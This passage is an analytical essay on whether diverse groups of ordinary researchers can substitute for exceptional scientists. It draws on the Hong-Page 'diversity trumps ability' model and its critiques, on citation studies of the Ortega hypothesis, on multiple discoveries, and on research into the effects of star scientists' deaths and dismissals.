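Most people who entered InnoCentive's contests worked alone, so a chemist who got stuck couldn't hand the problem to someone who might have known what to do next. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled groups whose members take over from one another when they get stuck. They found that a group of ten problem solvers picked at random usually did better than a group of the ten best individual performers, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant differences in how people picture a problem and search for solutions, which may or may not go along with differences in background. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, report that people have cited the result in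 support of a university's diversity requirement and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

### How the model works

The possible solutions to a problem are points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, searches the ring by a simple rule. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It does the same for four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, each time from its current position, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The next agent starts from that point, and the group finishes when no member can improve on the result. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches alone across all starting points.

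A ring of eight points is enough to show how weaker agents can win.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose each agent has two different step lengths between 1 and 3, which gives six possible agents. The best are (1, 2) and (2, 1), which both average 93.75 alone. From point 1, agent (1, 2) moves to point 3 and then to point 5, where it stops because points 6 and 7 are lower. Agent (2, 1) also stops at point 5. These two agents finish at the same point as each other from every start, so they still average 93.75 when they work together.

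Alone, agents (1, 3) and (2, 3) average only 82.5 and 78.75, but together they reach the ring's highest value, 100, from every starting point. From point 2, for example, agent (1, 3) moves to point 3 and gets stuck at a value of 60. Agent (2, 3) then moves two points to point 5 and three more to point 8, where the value is 100. A pair picked at random from the six agents averages about 97.

If one agent had all three step lengths, it would reach 100 alone from every start, and no group could do better.

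### Why the random groups won

Hong and Page's ring had 2,000 points, and each agent had three different step lengths. The table gives their averages over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The agents differed little in ability. In one typical run with steps up to 12, the best of the 1,320 possible agents averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst averaged 84.3. Choosing ten agents at random instead of the ten best lowered their average individual score by only 1.5 points. No agent stood out the way a top physicist does, so the simulation can't show whether variety makes up for a large difference in ability.

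The random groups won because they had more step lengths to try. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) reran the simulation with steps up to 20 and listed the agents from one run. The ten best had only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, and several had the same three lengths in a different order. A sample group of ten random agents had 19 of the 20, although 16 would be more typical.

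A group gets stuck at a point only if all the points its members can reach from there are lower. On a random ring, a point has a 1 in 11 chance of being higher than ten given others, and a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than nineteen. The ten best agents could therefore get stuck at roughly 180 points, compared with 100 for the random ten. The values of those points would average about 92 for the best agents and 95 for the random ones, a gap similar to the one in the simulation.

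Thompson doubted that diversity was the cause. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation only illustrates a well-known advantage of randomness in algorithms. But Hong and Page's measure compares two agents' step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2) and (2, 1) as completely different. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. This supports Hong and Page's explanation, but not their measure of diversity.

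### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. With a correction by Thompson, and with the unstated assumptions that Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out, it requires the following:

1. All agents value solutions in the same way, one solution is the best, and no two are equally good.
2. No agent ever moves to a worse solution, and an agent that has stopped gains nothing by searching again.
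3. No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. From every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can find an improvement.
5. A single agent has the highest average.
6. A group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve.
7. There are unlimited copies of every agent, and random selection gives each kind of agent some chance of being picked.

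Hong and Page prove that under these conditions, with probability one, group sizes exist for which a random group does better than an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random crowd.

Thompson explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for the six agents on the small ring. Fifty rolls have a better than 99.9% chance of producing every agent at least once, and a group with all six agents always reaches 100. In 10,000 rolls, the fifty best performers will almost certainly all be copies of (1, 2) and (2, 1), so together they will average 93.75, as either would alone.

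### Do the assumptions contain the conclusion?

Thompson argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If no agent can always succeed alone, but all of them together always succeed, then the full group must do better than copies of any one agent. She adds that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer with six applicants can't choose fifty people at random. The proof relies on a group large enough to include every kind of agent. With steps up to 20, there are 6,840 agents, and it would take about 64,000 random picks on average to include them all.

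The theorem can't explain the simulation either, since those groups had only 10 or 20 members. The simulation also breaks the condition that some agent can always find an improvement. No agent can leave a point that is higher than all of the next 20, and a random ring of 2,000 points has about 95 such points, including the best one.

Thompson also found an error. Hong and Page hadn't ruled out solutions of equal value, so an agent could satisfy their condition by moving to an equally good solution rather than a better one. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because Page had fixed it in a 2007 book by adding an assumption. They also regard the simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main support for Hong and Page's claim. Thompson complains that the model is artificial, and they reply that one could say the same of almost any computer model in social science.

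Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, goes further and calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. He thinks she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he sees value in her discussion of randomness.

The defenders are right that a theorem can be useful even if it follows easily from its assumptions, but this one assumes much of what the foundation needs to find out. If the foundation already knew that, for every incomplete proof, someone in its group could improve it, it would have little reason to worry about replacing an exceptional mathematician.

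Romaniega's main objection is that extra copies of an agent add nothing in Hong and Page's model, because an agent gains nothing by searching again. A million copies of Einstein would do no better than one, and a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would make no more progress on a famous problem than Tao alone. Real people with the same skills could divide the work, or continue where a colleague ran out of time. Hong and Page acknowledge that their simplified proof makes the best performers identical, and write that these performers are only similar in a more general version. But the model still gives similar people no benefit from dividing the work.

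Romaniega also points out that a large enough random group will almost surely include the best agent, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary agents can replace an exceptional one. But he goes too far in claiming that a random group in his four-point example can't win without the best agent. That agent averages 12/16 alone, while the other two together average 13/16. In Hong and Page's simulation, ten random agents had only about a 7% chance of including any of the ten best, so the random groups usually won without them.

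Another of Romaniega's examples shows why the theorem needs a single best agent. Suppose four solutions have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent can move only from the third to the fourth, and another can move only from the first or second to the third. Each averages 0.625 alone, but together they always reach the best solution. Here the two best performers complement each other, so no other group can beat them. An exact tie is unlikely, but as Romaniega notes, measurements of people's ability are uncertain, so several people may be practically tied for best.

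### When skill carries over to new problems

An agent that does well on one of Hong and Page's rings has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues compared the nine best agents on each of 100 random rings and found no step length that was consistently useful. They suggest thinking of these agents as lucky rather than expert, because experts should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

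To model expertise, they made the rings smoother. They gave random values to some points and joined these with straight lines, so neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points with random values.

On completely random rings, nine random agents averaged 94.8 and the nine best averaged 92.5. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. With steps up to 12, this advantage disappeared at a smoothing factor of about 4. Above that, the best agents did very slightly better, by 76.0 to 75.6 at a factor of 6.

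Smoothing also made agents' scores on one ring a much better guide to their scores on another. At a smoothing factor of 6, step lengths of 1 and 12 each appeared in over 99% of the best agents' rules. Short steps let an agent climb a slope, and long ones let it jump across a valley. A group of experts can share these methods and still do well because they work on many problems.

The number of available methods matters too. With a smoothing factor of 8, random groups took the lead again once agents could use steps of up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups did better when the longest possible step was at least three times the smoothing factor. A few good methods cover a smaller share of the options when the range is wide.

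The results also depended on how group members worked together. In a relay, each agent continues from the previous one's result. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all agents search from the same point, and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point. Hong and Page's results didn't seem to depend on this choice, but over the wider range of rings that Grim and colleagues tested, tournaments gave random groups a considerable advantage. Random agents also tended to do better than the best agents when groups were larger, and worse when they were smaller. Groups that mixed the two often did better than either kind alone, so an organisation may not have to choose between ability and variety.

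### Experiments with people

Real groups can also work in relay, with each person building on the previous person's solution. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and an experiment to compare this method with one in which everyone worked separately and the group kept the best solution. The better method depended on both the individuals' skill and the complexity of the problem.

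The eight-point ring shows what a relay can add. If agents (1, 3) and (2, 3) search separately from the same starting point, the better of their two results averages 95, which already beats the best agent's 93.75. Working in relay raises the average to 100. But a relay can do worse than separate attempts if the first agent reaches a dead end that none of the others can leave.

People may also fail to recognise the best solution, whereas the agents in the model always recognise it. *The more the merrier?* examined nominal groups, whose members work separately, on strategic problems whose answers are hard to prove right. It found that large groups might not be preferable on the more complex problems.

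Ability also seems to matter more on some tasks than on others. According to earlier research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, probably because their errors partly cancel out. Ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. The foundation's conjecture is a problem of this kind.

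### Which research problems resemble the model?

Engineers trying to make a battery last longer face a problem much like Hong and Page's. They can measure whether a change helps, and anyone can continue from the best design so far. A chemist and a physicist will probably run out of ideas at different points. If none of the engineers is much better than the rest, a varied team may well do better than a team of the top scorers on a test.

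Exceptional scientists are less like the best agents on a random ring, because their advantage seems to last. Physicists' Q values were stable over their careers, and programmers' earlier TopCoder ratings helped predict their scores on new problems. Such research is more like Grim and colleagues' smoother rings, where a small group of the best agents did at least as well as a random group.

The conjecture differs from the model in other ways. Mathematicians may disagree about which of two incomplete proofs is closer to success. They may also have to abandon an approach that has produced good partial results and start again with one that looks worse, which the agents in the model never do. A varied group would still help if every specialist were stuck at the same step and someone from another branch of mathematics knew how to get past it. But if only the exceptional mathematician could take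 that step, the group would fail without her, however varied it was.

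## Do breakthroughs depend on a few scientists or on many?

Even if only an exceptional mathematician can take the decisive step in a proof, she may need smaller results that hundreds of ordinary colleagues proved before her. If a foundation hired her and stopped paying them, it might get nothing. In the sociology of science, the view that major advances usually depend on modest work by many researchers is called the Ortega hypothesis. The opposing view, that they rest mainly on earlier work by a few outstanding scientists, is called the Newton hypothesis, after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

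The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, quotes the line as comfort for humble researchers, but Ortega thought that geniuses create the framework of theories and methods in which commonplace people can do useful, mechanical work. He didn't believe that mediocre people lead science forward, and he would probably have rejected the hypothesis that now bears his name.

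### Whose work do important papers cite?

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole studied this question in physics. According to the science blog Nintil, they took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up who had written the work it cited.

| Group | Share of physicists | Share of citations from the 84 papers | Citations per person, compared with physicists outside the group |
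|---|---|---|---|
| At one of nine leading departments | 21% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| With at least one award | 26% | 70% | 6.6 times |
| With more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% | 8.7 times |

Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. An earlier study, *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970), had claimed that physicists who make important discoveries depend "almost wholly" on a small group. The table doesn't support such a strong claim, since 57% of the citations went to physicists with fewer than 60 citations. The Coles accepted that 15% to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite.

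"The Ortega Hypothesis", a 1972 paper by Jonathan and Stephen Cole, suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. The blog Nintil takes this to mean roughly half as many new doctorates. The paper pointed out that 47% of the articles in the 1963 *Physical Review*, a leading journal, had one citation or none in the 1966 citation index. But that index counts only citations made in a single year. An article cited once a year for twenty years would be in this 47%, so the figure can't show that almost half the journal's articles had no influence.

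The Coles had a better argument, about how many other people could have done the same work. They thought it would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed the existence of quarks, but much easier to replace a scientist whom Gell-Mann cited once. A laboratory technician may do something essential that hundreds of other technicians could also do. A project like the space telescope described earlier has many essential jobs, but some are much easier to fill than others.

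Even so, a government that wanted to cut the number of scientists would have to know whom to keep. Nintil gives an example in which three top researchers cite 30 of their 100 colleagues and ignore the other 70. Nobody can identify the 70 who seem dispensable until the top researchers have published. If the government dismissed 70 of the 100 colleagues at random beforehand, it would lose 21 of the 30 useful ones on average.

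Stephen Cole later changed his mind about the cuts. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, followed assistant professors hired by American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The proportion of each year's recruits who published cited work within three years stayed about the same. If larger intakes had included mostly weaker people, that proportion should have fallen as hiring rose. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter, contrary to Price's view that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total.

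However, one citation is a very low standard for a contribution, and 45% of those hired between 1963 and 1965 still had none over eleven years. Only 25% reached five citations in any of the four periods that Cole and Meyer examined. The study therefore shows that twice as many recruits would probably include twice as many useful physicists, but it can't show the same for people like Gell-Mann.

### Later tests with millions of references

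In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test. They took about 868,000 papers from 2003 and 9.8 million of their references, all to papers published since 1996, and ranked both the citing and the cited papers by citations over five years. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis were right, the most successful papers would cite middling work as often as middling papers do. If luck decided everything, a paper's success would be unrelated to that of its references.

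In the life, health, physical and social sciences, the most cited 1% of papers referred to others in the top 1% more often than less cited papers did. Nintil reads the chart for the life sciences as showing that more than half of the top papers' references were to other top papers. For all life science papers, the share was somewhat above 20%. The differences between top papers and the rest were much smaller in the physical and social sciences. The database covered only 3% of the references in the social sciences.

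Researchers might copy references to famous papers, as in Simkin's model. Bornmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002, whose later success researchers writing in 2003 couldn't have known. The results hardly changed, so the fame of older papers can't explain most of the pattern. Popular topics might explain some of it, since two papers about the same fashionable gene may both collect many citations, and the later one will probably cite the earlier. Large research programmes that cite their own work may also contribute. Bornmann and colleagues add that top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have appeared without it.

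Liu, Kunal and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science*, found the same long-term relationship in over 30 million papers. They also found that, among papers whose references eventually became equally well cited, the most successful were those whose references still had few citations when the papers appeared. About 15% of papers reached the top 5% when at least 90% of their references' eventual citations were still to come, compared with only about 4% when less than 60% were.

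One of Liu and colleagues' examples is John Goodenough's 1955 theory of magnetism in certain metal oxides, which had fewer than 15 citations when experimenters took it up in the 1990s. A funder who judged the theory by its citations in 1980 would have thought it unimportant. So even if breakthroughs depend on a few outstanding papers, supporting only work that is already famous could prevent some breakthroughs. But Liu and colleagues' measure relies on hindsight. A successful paper can make its sources famous, which may explain part of what looks like good judgement about neglected work.

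### What reference lists leave out

The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts criticized the Coles' study because reference lists are incomplete. If a paper combines ten earlier results and later authors cite only that paper, their reference lists omit the ten earlier results. *Going beneath the shoulders of giants* (2019) tries to recover such influences by following whole chains of citations. But a chain can't include instruments, routine measurements, teaching or failed experiments that nobody cited.

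Suppose an astronomer's paper cites ten people, six of them eminent, and uses data from a detector that forty uncited engineers and technicians built and calibrated. Eminent scientists make up 60% of the people she cites, but only 12% of the people whose work she used. Leaving out uncited work matters most in experimental science, the kind Ortega was writing about.

Incomplete references can also hide the influence of the elite. Nintil points out that if every paper mentioning PCR, a method of copying DNA, cited one of the original papers on it, citations would be even more concentrated. Nobody knows whether complete references would show more influence from elite scientists or from ordinary ones. On teaching, the Coles replied that leading scientists mostly train one another, since 80% of American Nobel laureates had taken their doctorates at just nine universities. That figure leaves out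 the schoolteachers and college lecturers who taught the laureates before their doctorates.

The MacRobertses' objection is strong against the claim that most researchers contribute nothing. It is weaker against the Coles' claim that most researchers are easy to replace, because that depends on who else could have done the work, which citations don't record. An engineer whom nobody cites may have a hundred colleagues who could have built the same detector.

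### When several people find the same thing

Multiple discovery, in which two or more researchers independently reach the same result, gives more direct evidence of who else could have made a discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases. According to the essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks to find them. The essay's examples include logarithms and the prediction of the planet Neptune, which two scientists made separately in 1846. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, and don't depend on any one inventor.

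In the 1960s, Robert Merton took up the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, arguing that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He still thought genius mattered, because a great scientist makes alone the discoveries that would otherwise take several people. Suppose a physicist makes thirty discoveries, each of which a different colleague would have made a few years later. It would take thirty people to replace her, even though none of the discoveries depends on her.

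Scientists who independently make the same discovery need not be ordinary. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, but all four were well above the median in their fields. A multiple discovery proves that at least one other person could do the work, but it doesn't prove that most researchers could.

Merton and Simonton used a simple probability model to explain how often multiples occur. Suppose each of the foundation's thousand mathematicians has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem. The number who succeed closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many independent opportunities. If the average number of successes is m, the chance of exactly k is e^(−m) × mᵏ/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Here m is 1, so there is a 37% chance that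 nobody finds the proof, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

So 58% of the proved theorems have only one discoverer, even though all thousand mathematicians are equally able. A lone discoverer is therefore weak evidence of rare ability. The model also predicts that triple discoveries should be m/3 times as common as double ones, so a researcher with a list of multiple discoveries can estimate m and work out how many discoveries had one discoverer or none. Simonton analysed Ogburn and Thomas's list, and the technology writer Kelly (2010) takes his results to confirm that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

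However, the model assumes that all discoveries are equally hard. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiples, including 264 from Merton and 1,434 from Simonton. All four contained more discoveries with many independent discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. This could happen if some discoveries are much easier than others. If half of them average 1.9 discoverers and the other half average 0.1, the overall average is still 1, but researchers miss 15% of the easy discoveries and 90% of the hard ones. Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But even a very long list of multiples would not rule out some breakthroughs that only one person could have made.

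### How similar are "the same" discoveries?

Li and colleagues collected one of their four sets from citation records, treating breakthroughs as equivalent when later authors cited each of them in place of the same earlier paper. In one case, the structure of DNA, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements, and only they had worked out how the two strands pair up. The case shows that Franklin was close to the answer, but it is a poor example of two independent discoveries.

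Many disputed cases of multiple discovery depend on how closely two results must match. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) cites the view that Bernoulli numbers, a particular sequence of fractions, are a much more specific discovery than determinants, which makes it more striking that two separate mathematical cultures found them. *Re-inventing Willis*, which covers work on lopsided distributions, counts a rediscovery only if somebody found the same thing in the same way. Even by this strict rule, almost everything on its list seems to have at least two discoverers.

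Rediscovery can take a long time. Whitty's examples include two theorems about volumes and surface areas that Pappus found around AD 300 and Paul Guldin found in the seventeenth century. Without Pappus, mathematicians would still have had the theorems, but about 1,300 years later.

Automatic searches have similar problems. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched a database of 55 million papers for pairs that were followed by similar later work. They then examined the ten papers for which their measure of how far a paper breaks with earlier work differed most from an older measure. All ten were related to simultaneous breakthroughs. But Kim and colleagues count a breakthrough as simultaneous even if the same authors published it in two papers, so a pair found this way may not be two independent discoveries.

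On the other hand, near-misses are rarely recorded. A chemist who is six months from a result may abandon it when she reads a rival's paper, and another may never start because a famous laboratory is already working on it. Neither appears in any list of multiple discoveries, although either might have made the discovery if the winner hadn't. Such lists can therefore understate how many people could have made a discovery, even if they overstate how often people found the same thing.

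### Races to publish first

The management scholar Michaël Bikard looks for multiples among "twin" papers, which later authors repeatedly cite side by side. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) also uses twin papers, but only those published in the same year. Journal editors chose to publish some twins together in the same issue. Both methods can find a multiple only if two papers on it were published.

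Structural biologists leave better records because they deposit the protein structures they work out in the Protein Data Bank. Even if a team loses the race to publish and never writes a paper, its structure can still be in the database. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find teams that had been working on the same structure. They identified more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*.

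Losing teams received 21% fewer citations, but they usually published anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) estimated that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. So without the winning team, another team would have provided each of these structures soon afterward. However, the database omits teams that gave up before they had a structure to deposit.

Among protein structures, the most important discoveries seem to be the easiest to replace. Stein (2021) found in her doctoral thesis that structures with greater scientific potential attracted more competitors, who finished them faster and at lower quality. Many teams study a protein involved in a common disease because its importance is obvious. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) likewise argues that discoveries a single step beyond current knowledge attract intense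 competition. An exceptional scientist who wins such races may therefore be easy to replace, but one who works on problems that nobody else thinks promising may have no rivals.

### The Higgs mechanism and general relativity

In 1964, three groups published the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles acquire mass, within about three months of one another. Robert Brout and François Englert were first, followed by Peter Higgs and then by Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. Particle physics would probably have lost little time if Higgs had never become a physicist. But all six were trained theorists working at the forefront of their field, so the case gives no reason to think that six median physicists would have found the mechanism.

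General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is much harder to judge. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at closely related equations in November 1915, the month Einstein completed the theory. Hilbert might have finished it within weeks if Einstein had stopped work that October. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer and was building on his ideas, so he might not have worked on gravity at all if Einstein had never begun.

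Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, had a rival theory of gravity by 1913, but it wrongly predicted that gravity doesn't bend light. By the 1960s, physicists had reached Einstein's equations by another route, starting from the particle that would carry gravity in quantum theory. This suggests that somebody would have found general relativity within fifty years or so, but these physicists already knew which equations they were trying to reach. Guesses about how much later the theory would have come without Einstein therefore range from a few years to several decades. If it had taken until 1950, the world's other physicists together could have replaced Einstein, but only with a 35-year delay.

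## What is lost when an exceptional scientist leaves?

We can't observe how the twentieth century would have gone without Einstein, but economists have studied what happened after hundreds of less famous leading scientists died, lost their jobs or emigrated.

A star scientist is someone whom a study classes as exceptional by citations, output or prizes. When a star dies suddenly, the department loses the star but, at least at first, keeps everything else, so any change that follows is easier to attribute to the loss. Comparing departments with and without stars would be simpler, but a department with a star may also have more money, better students and stronger staff, which helped it attract the star.

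To measure the effect of a star scientist's death on collaborators, researchers need a comparison group, because scientists' output changes with age and from year to year. For example, a star's collaborators might publish 10 papers a year before the death and 9 afterwards, a drop of 10%. If similar scientists whose star collaborators lived went from 10 to 9.8, the death lowered output by only about 8%.

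Mass dismissals are almost as useful if the government picked people for reasons unrelated to their research. Emigration is weaker evidence because people choose to leave. The most able scientists may get the best offers abroad, or those who leave may be escaping a department already in decline.

### Collaborators after a sudden death

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) started with 10,349 leading American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. They had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, major awards, or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these scientists, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, they died at 57, after publishing 140 papers and working with 47 collaborators at American medical schools.

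Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of the 5,267 collaborators with scientists of similar age and past output who had worked with a star who didn't die. They gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals. After the death, the collaborators' yearly output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3% excluding papers written with the star. The fall became clear after three or four years, and the data, which ran to 2006, showed no sign of recovery. An earlier version, based on 161 deaths, put the fall at between 5% and 10%.

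Most of these collaborators were not working on a project with the star when the star died. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death. If the main problem had been losing a partner with particular skills, close collaborators should have suffered far more than occasional ones. The figures below are derived from the estimates for different groups.

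| Group of collaborators | Fall in output | Fall for the comparison in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the topics most similar to the star's (other collaborators) | 17% | 6% |
| Had worked with one of the most cited stars (with other stars) | 11% | 3% |
| Had written ten or more papers with the star (one or two papers) | 10% | 7% |
| Worked at the same institution as the star (elsewhere) | 5% | 9% |
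| Had trained under the star (other collaborators) | 3% | 8% |

Only the difference by topic was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the difference by citations came close. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas. The fall was no larger when the star had connections to the government panels that award grants, which suggests that the collaborators hadn't mainly lost help with getting funding. But Azoulay and colleagues couldn't check whether stars had used their influence with journal editors.

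These results give a rough idea of how much output is lost with a star. If 47 collaborators each lose 5.3% of their output, their combined loss is about what 2.5 collaborators produce. The star's own output is also lost, and the stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as the average collaborator. The total loss is therefore about what four collaborators produce. Replacing it would probably take more than four ordinary researchers, because many of the collaborators were exceptional too. In the combined sample of collaborators and their matches, 28% belonged to the original group of 10,349 leading scientists.

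### Who moves into the field afterwards?

That estimate assumes that nobody else publishes more after the star dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested that assumption by following research topics instead of people. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths are accepted because their opponents eventually die.

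The researchers examined 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, about half of them after a long illness. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, a computer program found other papers with similar titles, summaries and keywords. Each set counted as one topic, which gave 3,076 topics that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 topics in the same way from papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journals and years and had similar numbers of citations.

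After a star scientist died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers on the star's topic and everyone else published 8.6% more. These figures exclude the star's own papers. Overall, the number of papers rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Both changes kept growing, and within five years the extra papers fully made up for those the collaborators no longer wrote.

The two studies by Azoulay and colleagues are compatible because one followed the star's collaborators and the other followed the star's topics. Suppose a topic would have had 100 papers a year if the star had lived, 11 by collaborators and 89 by others, which is close to the actual proportions. After the death, the collaborators write roughly nine papers and the others roughly 97, so the topic's total rises to roughly 106 even though the collaborators write fewer. The collaborators' output fell much more on the star's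 topics than it did overall, which suggests that some of them moved to other subjects.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing on the topic before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the topic's central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't cite the star. The increase was largest among papers that later became very highly cited.

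This suggests that stars had been holding others back, though apparently not by blocking them directly. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The increase came mainly in topics that had lost an especially eminent star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Newcomers also seemed less common where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or formed a close-knit group, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

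Most of the increase followed the deaths of younger stars, so old professors defending outdated ideas can't be the whole explanation. The increase also doesn't prove that science as a whole would be better off without stars. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they must have written fewer papers on other topics. An outsider who avoids a problem because a star is likely to solve it first may also be making a sensible choice.

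If a foundation only wanted a certain number of papers on a topic, it would hardly need to replace a star scientist who died, because other scientists would move into the area. But those scientists would then do less of whatever they had been working on.

### German universities after 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that allowed it to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. The mathematics department at Göttingen lost more than half its members, while some other departments lost nobody. Economists can therefore compare departments that were under the same government but lost very different numbers of people.

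*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009; final version 2012) covered all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It compared scientists who stayed in departments that lost many colleagues to dismissal with those in departments that lost few or none. The losses had no detectable effect on how much the remaining scientists published, even when the dismissed colleagues had been outstanding. This agrees with the American finding that collaborators at the star's own institution suffered no more than collaborators elsewhere.

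Students may depend much more than established scientists on the people around them. In a separate 2010 study, Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics had less successful careers if their department had lost its best professors. *Superstar Extinction* can't measure such effects because it followed established faculty members, not the students and junior researchers who were in the star's laboratory when the star died.

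A department's output can also fall when its remaining members publish as much as before, because it loses the dismissed scientists' own papers. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) measured the output of whole departments and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing during the Second World War.

| Loss | Immediate fall in a department's output | Did the fall last? |
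|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

If departments' output followed a normal curve, a department at the 50th percentile would drop to the 42nd after losing a tenth of its scientists, and to the 48th after losing a tenth of its buildings. Builders can restore a laboratory within a few years, but an eminent physicist is harder to replace, and a department that has lost its best people may also be less attractive to good applicants. Losing facilities might matter more today in a field such as particle physics, where experiments depend on an accelerator.

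Waldinger also found that dismissing star scientists caused much larger falls in output than dismissing scientists in general. The number of scientists dismissed is therefore a poor guide to how much a department lost. But many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so German science lost far more than world science did.

### When Soviet mathematicians emigrated

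During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different areas. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Their arrival was unrelated to how any particular area of American mathematics was doing, so it is a useful test of what happens when exceptional scientists join a field.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians in areas where Soviet mathematicians were strong with those in areas where the Soviets were weak. The Americans who faced more competition published less after 1992. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for the lost output, but there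 was little sign that they greatly increased the total.

A likely reason is that the number of university jobs and the space in good journals grew much more slowly than the number of able mathematicians. The Americans who lost out might also have learned from the newcomers, since the two countries had developed different methods, but competition seems to have mattered more. If the foundation creates a new job for an exceptional mathematician, it gains all of her results, but if it gives her a job that somebody else would have had, it gains only the difference between their results.

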